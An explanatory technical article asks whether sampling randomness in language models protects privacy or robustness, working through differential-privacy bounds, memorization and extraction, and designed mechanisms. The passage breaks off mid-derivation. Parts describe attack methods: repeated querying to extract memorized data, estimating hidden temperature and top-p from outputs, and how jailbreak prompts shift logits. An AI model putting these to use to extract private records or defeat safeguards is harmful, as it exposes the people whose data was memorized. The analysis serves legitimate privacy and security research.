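# Does decoding randomness in language models protect privacy or robustness?

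## What is random in a language model's output, and what would protection mean?

A large language model is a neural network that computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word), given the text so far. A separate procedure, the decoding algorithm, then picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Most chatbots pick at random, weighted by those probabilities, because always taking the most likely token tends to produce dull, repetitive prose. This is why the same question can get different answers.

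Language models memorize parts of their training data, sometimes including private details, and users can write prompts that elicit answers the developers trained the models to withhold. Some researchers and practitioners have inferred that random decoding is a partial defence against both problems, because a model may then reproduce a memorized phone number or give a withheld answer only occasionally. Whether it is a defence depends on what is random, what counts as protection, and what the attacker can do.

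### From scores to tokens

The network's raw output is a list of scores called logits, one for each token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the logits z into probabilities:

P(i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

T is the temperature. At T = 1, the formula gives the model's own distribution; higher values flatten it and lower values sharpen it. As T approaches 0, all the probability moves to the top-scoring token, and software treats T = 0 as an instruction to always pick that token, which is called greedy decoding.

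Suppose there are only two tokens, with logits 2 and 0. At T = 1 their weights are e² ≈ 7.39 and e⁰ = 1, so the first token's probability is 7.39 / 8.39, or about 0.88.

| Temperature | Chance of the first token | Chance of picking it 50 times running |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (greedy) | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.0018 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.00000016 |

The right-hand column unrealistically assumes the same choice at each of 50 steps, but it shows where the intuition about protection comes from. The probabilities multiply across steps, so at T = 1 sampling reproduces a 50-token passage made entirely of top-ranked tokens only about once in 570 tries. Sampling can also weaken protection, because it sometimes produces passages with even one second-ranked token, which greedy decoding never does.

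Two common settings cut the list of candidate tokens before the draw. Top-k sampling keeps the k most likely tokens. Top-p sampling, or nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Both then rescale the remaining probabilities to sum to 1, which makes the kept tokens more likely than before. In the example, top-p with p = 0.85 makes the output deterministic at T = 1, because the first token alone has probability 0.88, while at T = 2 it keeps both tokens. A token outside the set has a probability of exactly zero, so repeating the same prompt will never produce it at that step.

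### Why answers vary even at temperature 0

Greedy decoding should give the same answer every time, but on commercial services it often doesn't. The root cause is that computers round numbers to limited precision, so the order of additions can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* attributes the changing order in ordinary text generation to batch size. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch whose size depends on traffic, and the fastest way to split up a long sum depends on that size. Other people's requests can therefore alter the last digits of a user's logits, and those digits determine which token is chosen when two are nearly tied. The paper rejects the popular explanation that the order changes because parallel processor threads finish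 unpredictably, since the same matrix multiplication, repeated on the same chip, gives identical bits each time.

The lab gave Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 distinct answers. All were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the lab swapped in arithmetic routines whose order of addition does not depend on batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. These routines were slower. On a smaller model, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports the same pattern for another serving system, with between one and 18 distinct outputs in 50 trials in normal mode and exactly one in deterministic mode.

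To measure this leftover variation, Messina and Scotta (2026), in *Introducing Background Temperature to Characterise Hidden Randomness in Large Language Models*, run a stable local model at many known temperatures and record how often it repeats an output word for word. They then find the temperature at which this rate best matches that of a commercial model running at a nominal 0. This temperature is the commercial model's equivalent temperature in one computing environment, and the average over environments is its background temperature. Their estimates are 0.075 for OpenAI's gpt-4.1-nano, 0.065 for Google's gemini-2.0-flash, 0.015 for xAI's grok-3-mini and 0 for Anthropic's claude-sonnet-4.

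These pilot figures are rough. For gpt-4.1-nano, one reference model gave 0.05 and the other 0.10. The answers also stopped at 32 tokens. In the Feynman test, nothing diverged before token 103, so a 32-token cap would have made that system look perfectly deterministic. The cap may also explain the zero for claude-sonnet-4 (30 prompts, all answers identical).

Even the largest figure, T = 0.075, would provide very little protection. If the noise behaves like a temperature, which Messina and Scotta assume but do not prove, the runner-up in the two-token example would have about a three-in-a-trillion chance of being picked. Hidden noise matters only when the top tokens are nearly tied, and nobody chose how large it is.

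### Incidental protection and designed mechanisms

Operators set the temperature for text quality, and rounding noise varies with server load, so any protection from either is incidental. Designers of a protective mechanism, by contrast, first state a bound on privacy loss or on how often an attack can succeed, then calibrate the noise until they can prove the bound holds.

Decoding randomness acts after the network has computed its logits, whereas some defences add noise to the input, for instance by changing random characters in a prompt before the network processes it. The main example is randomized smoothing, which runs the model on many altered copies of the input and aggregates the results. Both kinds of noise make answers vary, so they are easy to confuse, but sampling does not change the logits. If a hostile prompt has pushed the probability of a harmful opening to 90%, the sampler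 will draw that opening nine times in ten.

Here, a training example counts as memorized if a suitable prompt can make the model generate a near-exact copy of it, the definition used in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024). This definition doesn't require the network to contain anything like a stored file. Extraction means getting the model to produce that copy. The usual test splits a training example into a prefix and a suffix, gives the model the prefix, and checks whether it continues with the suffix. The extraction probability, p_z, is the chance that one sampled answer reproduces the suffix. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give an answer its developers trained it to refuse.

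Differential privacy, the standard formal privacy guarantee, is a property of a randomized procedure rather than of any single output. A procedure is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets that differ in one record, the probabilities of each possible output differ by a factor of at most e^ε. At ε = 0.1 that factor is about 1.1, so someone who sees the output learns almost nothing about any one record. At ε = 10 it is about 22,000, so the guarantee is very weak. A looser version also allows a small additive slack, δ.

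Randomness is necessary for a useful guarantee of this kind, because a deterministic output that changes when one record changes reveals information about that record. But randomness is not sufficient. Softmax sampling does satisfy a bound of this form, but only if there is a limit on how much one record can change the logits, and a high temperature does not establish that limit.

### What the attacker may have

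The weakest attacker sends one query and gets one answer. Hayes and colleagues argue that this doesn't reflect real use well, because ordinary users query a model many times, and those who use an API, the interface for programs, can often choose the sampling scheme. An attacker who can set the temperature to 0 can turn off the deliberate randomness.

Some providers have been removing control over sampling settings. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) warn that requests to Claude Haiku 5.5, launched in October 2026, can return an error if they set temperature, top-p or top-k. According to a table that users compiled in the forum thread *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, OpenAI's reasoning models generally accept no sampling settings, though GPT-5.2 accepts temperature and top-p at a reasoning effort of "none". Restrictions like these keep users from changing the randomness, but users can still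 send the same prompt again.

Access to token probabilities is a bigger advantage, because the attacker can multiply the probabilities along a passage to get p_z, which would otherwise take many samples to estimate. *Bits Leaked per Query* (2025) compares how much information each answer leaks with how many queries an attack needs, for jailbreaks, theft of hidden system prompts and recovery of unlearned material. At the same temperature and top-p, showing the attacker logits or the model's reasoning tokens cut the number of queries by orders of magnitude. In the same experiments, less varied output was associated with less leakage across temperatures from 0.3 to 1.0, which fits poorly with the idea that variety protects. Access to token probabilities has also narrowed, though unevenly. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, another OpenAI forum thread, a user posted an error message stating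 that token probabilities are not available for reasoning models, but the same user still got some from GPT-5.1.

An attacker with open weights can run the network on their own machine, choose the decoding method, remove the server noise, and compute p_z for a suspected text in one pass without sampling.

Protection also depends on whether an attacker can check a guess. Phone numbers and credit card numbers can be verified outside the model, as Hayes and colleagues point out, so one correct answer among many wrong ones is as useful to the attacker as a correct answer on the first try. If the attacker can't check, the wrong answers partly hide the correct one, unless it recurs often enough to stand out.

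### Recovering hidden settings

In *Reverse-Engineering Decoding Strategies Given Blackbox Access to a Language Generation System*, Ippolito, Carlini and colleagues (2023) show that decoding settings can be estimated from generated text alone, even if the operator keeps them secret. They repeatedly asked ChatGPT for the roll of a twenty-sided die and saw only 14 of the 20 numbers. Truncation would explain the missing numbers, and the combined probability of the remaining outcomes gives an estimate of p. Four such prompts gave estimates between 0.74 and 0.86, averaging 0.81, which nobody outside OpenAI could check. On open models, where the true setting was known, their estimates of k were off by 0.9 to 2.3 on average.

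Temperature is recoverable too. Naseh, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *Stealing the Decoding Algorithms of Language Models*, start from the model's own probabilities for two tokens, p_i and p_j, and the frequencies p′_i and p′_j with which the service actually outputs them. Then

T = ln(p_i / p_j) / ln(p′_i / p′_j)

In the two-token example, the model's own odds are 7.39 to 1, with a logarithm of 2. If the service outputs the tokens at odds of 2.72 to 1, the logarithm is 1, so the temperature is 2/1 = 2. Top-k and top-p rescale both frequencies by the same factor, which cancels in the ratio, so the formula still holds after truncation if both tokens are kept. About 10,000 queries were enough for a good estimate. For GPT-3 at a true temperature of 0.7, the method estimated 0.701, and a full attack cost between $0.80 and $40 depending on the version of the model.

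Naseh and colleagues tested this method on their own set-ups, not live products, and it needs at least approximate values for the model's top two probabilities. Current services that withhold those probabilities and put hidden reasoning before the answer are probably harder targets. Still, a defence that works only while the temperature stays secret is weak, because *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes a statistical test that can detect from a service's responses when temperature or top-p has moved away from a reference setting.

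### Many tries

Suppose one try succeeds with probability p. It fails with probability 1 − p, and if the tries are independent, all n of them fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n

If an output has probability p = 1% on each try, the chance of seeing it at least once is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, after 100 tries and 95% after 299. The 50-token passage that came out once in 570 tries at T = 1 has an even chance of appearing at least once in about 395 tries.

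Hayes and colleagues use this formula to measure extraction. They call a text (n, p)-discoverably extractable if n independent samples produce it at least once with probability at least p, that is, if 1 − (1 − p_z)^n ≥ p. When they sampled from the open model Pythia 6.9B, the success rates in sets of 1,000 generations matched the formula's predictions for 250 Wikipedia passages. Seen this way, decoding randomness determines how many queries an attacker needs, and it protects only if something else, such as a rate limit, keeps the attacker from making that many.

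The formula fails when the tries are not independent draws with the same p. Ippolito and colleagues note that a service may reuse random seeds or return a cached answer. A hundred identical requests then amount to one. Greedy decoding has the same effect, apart from background noise. Earlier tries in a conversation affect later ones, because the model's refusals become part of the text it continues. An attacker who rewrites the prompt after each failure changes p, usually hoping to raise it, so a calculation from the first prompt's p can badly understate the risk.

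Averaging across requests can also mislead, because the same average can lead to very different results over repeated tries. Suppose an attack has an average single-try success rate of 1% across a hundred harmful requests. If each request has a 1% chance on every independent try, about 63 of them will have succeeded at least once after a hundred tries each. If one request succeeds every time and the other 99 never do, only that one will have succeeded.

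## What does sampling from a softmax guarantee by itself?

Sampling from a softmax is differentially private if there is a limit on how far one record can move the logits, but an ordinary sampler does not enforce one. Several papers nevertheless use this result to argue that ordinary text generation protects data, and that a higher temperature protects it better.

### Deriving the bound

Suppose a model answers the same prompt with access to one of two datasets that differ in one record. Let z_i be the logit of token i with the first dataset and z′_i its logit with the second. Assume that z_i and z′_i differ by at most Δ, the sensitivity, for every token and every preceding text. Yang and Zhu (2026), in *Differential Privacy in Generative AI Agents*, derive a privacy bound from this assumption in a few lines.

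Because z_i is at most z′_i + Δ,

exp(z_i / T) ≤ e^(Δ/T) × exp(z′_i / T)

Softmax divides this quantity by the sum of the same quantities for all tokens. Each term of the sum can be smaller with the first dataset by a factor of at most e^(Δ/T), so the sum can be too. In the worst case the numerator is larger by that factor and the denominator is smaller by it, which gives

P(i) ≤ e^(2Δ/T) × P′(i)

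The argument works just as well with the datasets swapped. One sampled token is therefore ε-differentially private, with ε at most 2Δ/T.

Probabilities multiply across tokens, and each of L tokens contributes a factor of at most e^(2Δ/T), so ε for a whole message is at most 2ΔL/T.

In the earlier two-token example, with logits 2 and 0 at T = 1, suppose one record lowers the first logit by 1 and raises the second by 1. The second token's probability rises from 0.12 to 0.50, a factor of 4.2, which is below the bound of e², or about 7.4. If the logits start at 10 and 0, the same shift multiplies the second token's probability by 7.39, almost exactly the maximum. So the bound is nearly exact for unlikely tokens, such as those in an unusual name or an account number.

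### The exponential mechanism

Frank McSherry and Kunal Talwar published a general method in 2007 for choosing privately from a list of options. Each option gets a quality score q that depends on the private data, and the method picks an option with probability proportional to

exp(ε × q / 2Δ)

where Δ is the most that one record can change any score. This is the exponential mechanism. If the options are tokens and the scores are logits, the formula is a softmax with 1/T = ε / 2Δ, which rearranges to the same ε = 2Δ/T.

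The designer of a private system enforces a limit Δ, chooses ε and calculates the temperature from them, but the operator of a chatbot usually knows neither value. *DP-MLM* (2024), which uses the exponential mechanism to rewrite text, states that temperature sampling is this mechanism by default if the logits are bounded.

### Whose data the bound covers

Later papers credit *The Limits of Word Level Differential Privacy* (Mattern, Weggenmann and Kerschbaum, 2022) with linking temperature to privacy. Mattern and colleagues wanted to hide who wrote a text. Earlier methods replaced each word separately with a randomly chosen near neighbour, which damaged the grammar and left the author's sentence structure in place. They instead trained GPT-2 to paraphrase whole passages and used temperature to control privacy. They treated any two input texts as neighbouring datasets, so a small ε would mean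 that a reader of the paraphrase could hardly tell which text went in. To address the condition, they constrained the logits to between 0 and 1, which caps Δ at 1. They also noted that the total ε grows with the length of the paraphrase.

Their results leave some doubt about what protected the writers' identities. On film reviews by ten writers, a classifier that guessed the writer scored 0.98 on the original texts, where 1 is perfect and 0 is random guessing. Trained and tested on paraphrases, it scored between 0.62 and 0.66 across temperatures from 0.1 to 20, so most of the protection probably came from paraphrasing itself. The paraphrases were also too fluent for the stated constraint. With logits between 0 and 1 and T = 1, the likeliest token is at most 2.7 times as likely as the least likely one, and GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens, so the output should look almost random. By the paper's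 automatic measure, the film-review paraphrases at that temperature were more fluent than the originals, so the experiment probably didn't use the sampler that the guarantee covers.

*PrivacyRestore* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a method for protecting a user's query to an online model, omits the condition. The user's device deletes sensitive phrases, such as "HIV" in a medical question, and sends a noisy vector that the server uses to steer the model towards a suitable answer. The noise on that vector is deliberately designed, but for the answer itself Zeng and colleagues rely on sampling, which they say prevents leakage because it acts as the exponential mechanism. Their proof arrives at 2Δ/T without giving Δ a value or a limit. They clipped the logits to between 0 and 1 for a rival paraphrasing method in the same paper, but they describe no such step for the server's answers.

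They also tried to recover the deleted phrases from the answers at five temperatures between 0.75 and 1.75. The attacks did badly at every temperature, and the measured frequency of the phrases in the answers stayed between 0.029 and 0.031. Zeng and colleagues take this as evidence that sampling works. But leakage barely changed even though the bound at 1.75 is less than half the bound at 0.75. They also didn't compare sampling with greedy decoding. Perhaps a diagnosis doesn't repeat many of the patient's symptoms, however the model picks its words.

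Yang and Zhu protect a third kind of data, the records in a company database connected to an AI assistant. They state the limit on Δ as an assumption and then recommend choosing the temperature that maximizes

E(T) + (λ/L) × T

Here E(T) is the expected usefulness of a message of length L at temperature T, and λ is the weight the company puts on privacy. At the best temperature, the usefulness lost per unit increase in temperature equals λ/L. Δ doesn't appear in the formula, so a company that doesn't know Δ can choose a temperature but can't tell what ε it guarantees. Dividing by L also means that, other things being equal, longer messages get a lower temperature, even though the paper's own bound is weaker for them.

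Their formula for E(T) also treats a whole message as a single draw from one large softmax, but real decoding rescales the probabilities at every token. *Surprise Masking* (2026), a paper on filtering private data, shows that this rescaling depends on all the alternatives at each step. The recommended temperature is therefore approximate even if the company knows Δ.

None of these bounds covers text that a model memorized in training. In all three settings, the network's weights stay fixed and only the text or data supplied to it changes. A training record affects the weights, so it can shift the logits for every prompt, and none of the three papers bounds that shift. Mattern and colleagues leave the protection of training data to methods that add noise during training. A related theorem in *Locally Differentially Private Document Generation Using Zero Shot Prompting* (Utpala, Hooker and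 Chen, 2023) assumes that the model never trained on the private documents.

### How large ε becomes

An ordinary network's logits are unbounded in theory, so Δ is infinite until someone limits it, as *Mask-Free Privacy Extraction and Rewriting* (2026) points out. Δ is the largest change in any logit, so it can be large even when most logits change only a little. In *InvisibleInk*, Vinod, Pillutla and Thakurta (2025) compared a model's logits with and without a private medical note in the prompt, and for over 95% of tokens the difference was within about 1. In a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, like that of the small model they mainly used, the other 5% is up to 1,600 tokens at every step, and these probably include the names and diagnoses specific to the note.

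The values below follow from ε = 2ΔL/T.

| Δ | Tokens (L) | Temperature | ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 20 |
| 10 | 100 | 1 | 2,000 |
| 10 | 100 | 2,000 | 1 |
| 1 | 100 | 1 | 200 |
| 0.005 | 100 | 1 | 1 |

An ε of 2,000 means that one record could change the probability of a message by a factor of up to e^2000, a number with 869 digits. Reducing ε to 1 through temperature alone would require T = 2,000. At that temperature, a token whose logit is 20 points higher than another's is only 1% more likely to be sampled, so the output is nearly uniform noise. At T = 1, an ε of 1 would require that no record change any logit by more than 0.005.

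Useful answers often need far larger shifts than that. Suppose someone asks a company assistant for an employee's job title, and the first token of the right answer has probability 0.99 if the record is in the database and 0.0001 if it isn't. The ratio is 9,900, and its natural logarithm is 9.2, so ε for that single token must be at least 9.2. If the model produces each digit of a ten-digit phone number with probability 0.99 when it has the record and 0.1 when it doesn't, the logarithms add up to about 23. An assistant that answers questions about individual records can't have a small ε for those records.

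The formula's ε is an upper limit on the effect one record could have, so a large value is not evidence of a leak. A model that ignores its database leaks nothing from it at any temperature, but someone who knows only that Δ is at most 10 would still calculate an ε of 2,000 for a 100-token answer. The job-title calculation gives a minimum for ε instead, because it starts from actual probabilities with and without the record.

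### What temperature does without the condition

Meisenbacher and Matthes (2024), in *Thinking Outside of the Differential Privacy Box*, tested temperature on its own, which they call quasi-DP. They had FLAN-T5-base, a small Google model, paraphrase blog posts at temperatures calculated as if Δ were 26.71, but did not restrict the logits to that range. They then trained a classifier on the paraphrases to identify which of ten bloggers had written each post. Perplexity here measures how improbable a text is under another language model, so garbled text scores high.

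| Temperature | Nominal ε per token | Attacker's score (originals: 66) | Similarity to original (maximum 1) | Perplexity (originals: 41) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.21 | 250 | 57 | 0.83 | 925 |
| 0.53 | 100 | 55 | 0.81 | 982 |
| 1.07 | 50 | 33 | 0.60 | 1,380 |
| 2.14 | 25 | 3 | 0.35 | 16,926 |

Temperature clearly affected the results of this experiment. But the setting that hid the authors also destroyed most of the text, and even there the nominal ε was 25 per token, which corresponds to a factor of about 70 billion.

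A higher temperature does not always make a particular secret less likely to appear. It makes strings made up entirely of top-ranked tokens rarer, but strings that include a lower-ranked token can become more common. This helps make sense of why *Bits Leaked per Query* found that less varied output went with less leakage. Differential privacy limits how much one record can change the probability of an output. The output can still appear often, as long as it would appear almost as often without the record.

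### Repeated queries

Privacy losses add up when someone runs several private procedures on the same data, a rule that *DP-GTR* (2025), another text-rewriting paper, calls the composition property. Ten 100-token answers with Δ = 10 at T = 1 have a combined ε of up to 20,000, the same as one 1,000-token answer. Even a strong guarantee weakens over many answers. If each answer has an ε of 0.1, a hundred answers can have a combined ε of 10.

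Adding up the per-token losses overstates the total when each loss is small, and sharper accounting rules exist. Under the rule that Vinod and colleagues use, 100 tokens with Δ = 0.1 at T = 1 give a total ε of about 5.8 with a slack δ of one in a million, while addition gives 20. With Δ = 10, the sharper rule gives more than 2,000, so it doesn't help where it is most needed.

These totals apply only to the sampled text. If a service also shows users the token probabilities, it reveals the numbers that sampling was supposed to obscure, and the bound no longer applies.

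### Truncation breaks the bound

The derivation assumes that every token has a nonzero probability. Top-k and top-p sampling break this assumption by setting some tokens' probabilities to zero. Changing one record can then move a token's probability from zero to a positive value, and no finite ε bounds the ratio between the two. Vinod and colleagues describe this as an infinite privacy loss.

With truncation, a very small shift in the logits is enough to break the guarantee. In the two-token example at T = 1, top-p sampling with p = 0.85 keeps only the first token. If one record lowers the first logit by 0.14 and raises the second by 0.14, the first token's probability falls just below 0.85, so the sampler keeps both tokens and picks the second about 15% of the time. An attacker who knows the two possible datasets and sees the second token even once knows for certain which one the model had.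 Without truncation, the same shift would have multiplied that token's probability by only 1.27. The looser version of differential privacy doesn't restore the guarantee either, because δ would have to be at least 0.15.

But truncation can make a particular leak impossible by removing one of the secret's tokens from the candidates. It can therefore weaken the formal guarantee while reducing the chance of a given leak.

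### A test with 250 samples

If Δ is unknown, one can try to measure the privacy loss directly, as Yang and Zhu did with GPT-2. They gave it a made-up list of cybersecurity incidents and asked for the most frequent type of attack, then repeated the question with a neighbouring version of the list. They sampled 250 answers of each length (2, 5 and 10 tokens) at temperatures from 0.1 to 2.0 and sorted them into a fixed set of labels. The estimated loss is the largest difference in any label's log frequency between the two lists. It generally fell as the temperature rose, as did two other measures of the distance between the sets of answers.

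That is the trend we would expect from the bound, but the test can't show that the loss is small. A label that appears with one list and never with the other would give an infinite estimate, so Yang and Zhu add a constant α, whose value they don't report, to every count. With α = 1, the estimate can't exceed ln(251/1), or about 5.5, even if the true loss is 50 or infinite. It reaches that limit when a label appears 250 times with one list and never with the other.

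The test would usually miss rare leaks. Suppose the model reveals a confidential detail once in 10,000 answers with one list and never with the other. The true privacy loss is infinite, but the chance of seeing the detail even once in 250 samples is about 2.5%. If it doesn't appear, both counts are zero and it adds nothing to the estimate. If it appears once, it adds ln(2/1), or about 0.7. Sorting answers into labels can hide more leaks, because two answers that differ in a revealing detail may get the same label. Differential privacy also has to hold for every pair of neighbouring datasets, and this test used only one pair.

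### The same inequality as robustness

The derivation doesn't depend on why the logits changed, so the result also limits how much a disturbance other than a record can alter the output. *Permute-and-Flip* (Zhao, Li and Wang, 2024) uses it this way. It defines a decoder as robust if, when no logit changes by more than some amount d, the logarithm of each token's probability changes by at most a constant times d. For softmax sampling the constant is 2/T. Greedy decoding, top-k and top-p don't meet the definition, for the same reason that truncation breaks the privacy bound.

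Zhao and colleagues propose a decoder, permute-and-flip, that has the same constant but chooses high-scoring tokens more often. It shuffles the vocabulary and goes through the tokens in that order, accepting each with probability

exp((z_i − z_max) / T)

where z_max is the highest logit. The top token's acceptance probability is 1, so the search always stops there if not before. With logits 2 and 0 at T = 1, softmax picks the worse token 12% of the time. Permute-and-flip picks it only if it comes first in the shuffle, which happens half the time, and then passes its own test, which has a probability of 0.135. That makes about 7%. Averaged over many draws, the logit of the chosen token is never lower than with softmax at the same temperature, and in the best case its shortfall from the top logit is half as large. This is a real improvement in text quality for the same stability, but it doesn't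 make the output any more stable than softmax does.

The guarantee is useful for small disturbances. If rounding noise on a server changes each logit by at most 0.001, then at T = 1 no token's probability changes by more than about 0.2%. Greedy decoding has no such guarantee, which is why rounding differences could change answers in the Feynman test.

Zhao and colleagues also mention jailbreaks and poisoned training data as reasons to want robustness. For jailbreaks, the guarantee matters only if a hostile prompt moves the logits slightly, and nothing in the decoder ensures that. Suppose the harmful opening of an answer has a logit 10 below that of a refusal, which gives it a probability of about 0.005% at T = 1. A prompt that raises its logit by 5 and lowers the refusal's by 5 makes the two equally likely, which the 2/T bound allows. Attackers can rewrite as much of the prompt as they like.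 A model whose logits barely changed with the prompt would be hard to jailbreak, but it would give nearly the same answer to every question.

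## When does randomness give a provable privacy bound?

Softmax sampling would be private if there were a limit on how far one record can move the logits. In a few other settings, researchers have shown that randomness not added for privacy still helps hide individual records, but none of these results extends usefully to large language models.

### Posterior sampling, GANs and training noise

In Bayesian statistics, the posterior is a probability distribution over a model's possible parameter settings, given the data. Posterior sampling means publishing one random draw from it instead of the best-fitting setting. *Latent Dirichlet Allocation Model Training with Differential Privacy* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2020) credits Wang and colleagues (2015) and Dimitrakakis and colleagues with first showing that, under certain conditions, such a draw can be private without added noise.

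Drawing a parameter setting from the posterior can give a privacy bound because the posterior has the same form as the exponential mechanism. The probability of a setting is proportional to its prior probability times the exponential of a score, which is the total log-likelihood of the records. If replacing one record changes that total by at most Δ for every setting, the 2Δ/T bound applies with T = 1, so one draw has an ε of at most 2Δ.

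If a coin's chance of heads is between 0.1 and 0.9, changing one recorded toss from heads to tails changes the log-likelihood by at most ln 9, or about 2.2, so one draw from the posterior has an ε of at most 4.4. If the chance of heads can be anything from 0 to 1, the change has no limit and this bound no longer applies.

For a language model, a record is a document, and its log-likelihood is the log of the probability the model gives the whole text. Suppose some set of weights has memorized one 1,000-token document and gives another document of that length an average log-probability of −3 per token. Swapping the two changes the total log-likelihood by about 3,000, so the bound on ε is at least 6,000. Training also searches for weights that fit well instead of drawing them from the posterior. The theorem is about a random choice of weights, but decoding picks tokens at random while the weights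 stay fixed.

Even in much simpler text models, the randomness of sampling may not protect everything an attacker can see. Latent Dirichlet allocation sorts the words in a document collection into topics. A common way to train it repeatedly draws a random topic for each word, which works like an exponential mechanism. Zhao and colleagues count that randomness towards privacy, treating a single word as the record. But an attacker who can watch the training also sees word counts, so they add noise at every iteration to protect those counts.

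A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of a generator, which learns to imitate the training data, and a discriminator, which learns to distinguish the generator's samples from real ones. Lin, Sekar and Fanti (2022), in *On the Privacy Properties of GAN-generated Samples*, proved that samples from an ordinary GAN are differentially private under some assumptions. If the GAN is trained on m records and n samples are published, then for a fixed ε the slack δ is proportional to n/m.

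That is a very weak bound, as the paper points out. Someone who picks n of the m original records at random and publishes them unaltered satisfies differential privacy with ε = 0 and δ = n/m. With m = 100,000 and n = 100, δ is only 0.001, yet 100 people's records are published. A meaningful guarantee therefore needs a δ far below 1/m.

Lin and colleagues also bound membership inference, where an attacker tries to tell whether a given record was in the training data. The attacker's advantage over guessing shrinks at least as fast as m^(−1/4), even if the attacker has unlimited samples. Halving this bound takes 16 times as much data.

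The proofs assume, among other things, that the discriminator's output has a fixed limit and that the trained generator comes close to the distribution from which the data were drawn. A language model that has memorized a rare passage does not match that distribution on the passage, because it gives the text a far higher probability than the text has in the wider population. The theorem also covers only unprompted samples, whereas an attacker can give a language model the opening of a suspected document. And a public chatbot may produce more answers than it had training documents, in which case n/m exceeds 1 and the bound guarantees nothing.

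The third source of randomness is training. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard training method, adjusts a model's weights after each small batch of examples. The order of the examples is random, so two runs on the same data end with different weights. In *An Empirical Study on the Intrinsic Privacy of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Hyland and Tople (2019) asked whether this variation could hide a single example from someone who sees the final weights but not the random seed. In their experiments, changing the seed almost always moved the weights further than changing one example did.

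They treated the variation as Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ and applied a standard formula:

ε = Δ × √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / σ

Here Δ is the furthest one example can move the weights. For logistic regression, a simple classifier, ε was between 3.95 and 23.10 across four datasets. Using measured values of Δ instead of the theoretical limit reduced ε to between 1.25 and 4.22. For neural networks, ε was above 40.

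These values are not guarantees. The formula holds only for ε below 1, as Hyland and Tople note, and all their values are higher. They also estimate a single σ for all the weights, so the method could miss an example that moves the weights in a direction that hardly varies between seeds. For example, if every run memorizes the same phone number, variation in the rest of the network doesn't hide it.

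In practice, the paper proposes counting the natural variation towards a target of ε = 1 and adding only the noise still needed, which made private logistic regression somewhat more accurate. Large language models have no known theoretical limit on Δ, and the results for neural networks suggest that the natural variation would contribute very little.

### What designed mechanisms add

A designed mechanism imposes the missing limit, whatever the network computes. The mechanisms below protect different things, so their budgets are not directly comparable.

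| Mechanism | What counts as one record | What the attacker sees |
|---|---|---|
| Clipping the logits | The whole document in the prompt | A paraphrase of it |
| Mixing with a uniform distribution | One training example | Answers to any prompts |
| Clipping differences from a public model | One of several reference texts | The generated texts |
| Noise matched to disagreement in an ensemble | One fine-tuning document | Answers to any prompts, and all the candidate models |
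| Training with differential privacy | One training example | The weights, and so anything computed from them |

### Clipping the logits

DP-Prompt, the method that Utpala and colleagues propose, asks a language model to paraphrase a private document so that readers can't tell who wrote it. At each step the algorithm clips the logits to a range from b₁ to b₂, which means that it replaces any higher value with b₂ and any lower value with b₁. It then samples from the whole vocabulary at temperature T. Clipping caps Δ at b₂ − b₁, so the earlier bound for L tokens becomes

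ε = 2L(b₂ − b₁) / T

Suppose the logits range from 0 to 5 and T = 1. Each token adds 2 × 5 / 1 = 10 to ε, so a total budget of ε = 10 allows a single token. Raising the temperature allows more tokens but makes each one more random. The last column below shows the highest probability any token can have in a vocabulary of 32,000, which occurs when its logit is at the top of the range and all the others are at the bottom.

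| Width of clip range | Temperature | ε per token | Tokens for a budget of 10 | Highest possible probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 40 | 0 | 99.99% |
| 5 | 1 | 10 | 1 | 0.46% |
| 5 | 10 | 1 | 10 | 0.005% |
| 5 | 100 | 0.1 | 100 | 0.003% |

A uniform draw would give every token a probability of 0.003%, so the hundred tokens in the bottom row are practically noise. No choice of range and temperature avoids this, because the privacy loss and the highest possible probability both depend only on the ratio of range to temperature. For the best token to have even a 50% chance, the range must be about 10.4 times the temperature. The privacy loss is then 20.7 per token, so a single such token would exceed a budget of 10.

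Utpala and colleagues ran their main experiments without clipping, partly because they couldn't access ChatGPT's logits. When ChatGPT paraphrased film reviews at T = 1.5, a sentiment classifier did as well on the paraphrases as on the originals, while the score for identifying the author fell by 46%, or by 26% if the attacker had trained on paraphrases. They argue that the guarantee holds without clipping because a computer's number format limits the logits. The format does limit them, but the resulting guarantee is too weak to be useful. Their open models used a 16-bit format whose largest value is 65,504, so the formula gives an ε of about 26 million for a 150-token paraphrase at T = 1.5.

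They also tested clipping on two open models, with clip ranges learned from other data. Clipping had the largest effect on StableLM with 7 billion parameters at T = 0.75, where it lowered the author-identification score from 0.53 to 0.45 and the sentiment score from 0.71 to 0.65. Text that keeps this much of its meaning needs a wide clip range, so the formal ε must still have been very large. Generation with clipping takes the same amount of computation as ordinary generation. As with the GPT-2 paraphrases in the previous section, most of the practical protection probably comes from the paraphrasing.

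### Mixing the output with a uniform distribution

Majmudar, Dupuy and colleagues (2022), in *Differentially Private Decoding in Large Language Models*, try to protect the training data of a finished model without retraining it. They replace the model's probability q for each token with

q′ = λq + (1 − λ)/V

where V is the size of the vocabulary and λ is between 0 and 1. This amounts to using the model's distribution with probability λ and otherwise picking any token in the vocabulary at random.

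The bound needs no assumption about how training examples affect the logits. However the model behaves, q is between 0 and 1, so q′ is at least (1 − λ)/V and at most λ + (1 − λ)/V. The ratio of these two limits gives the largest possible ε per token:

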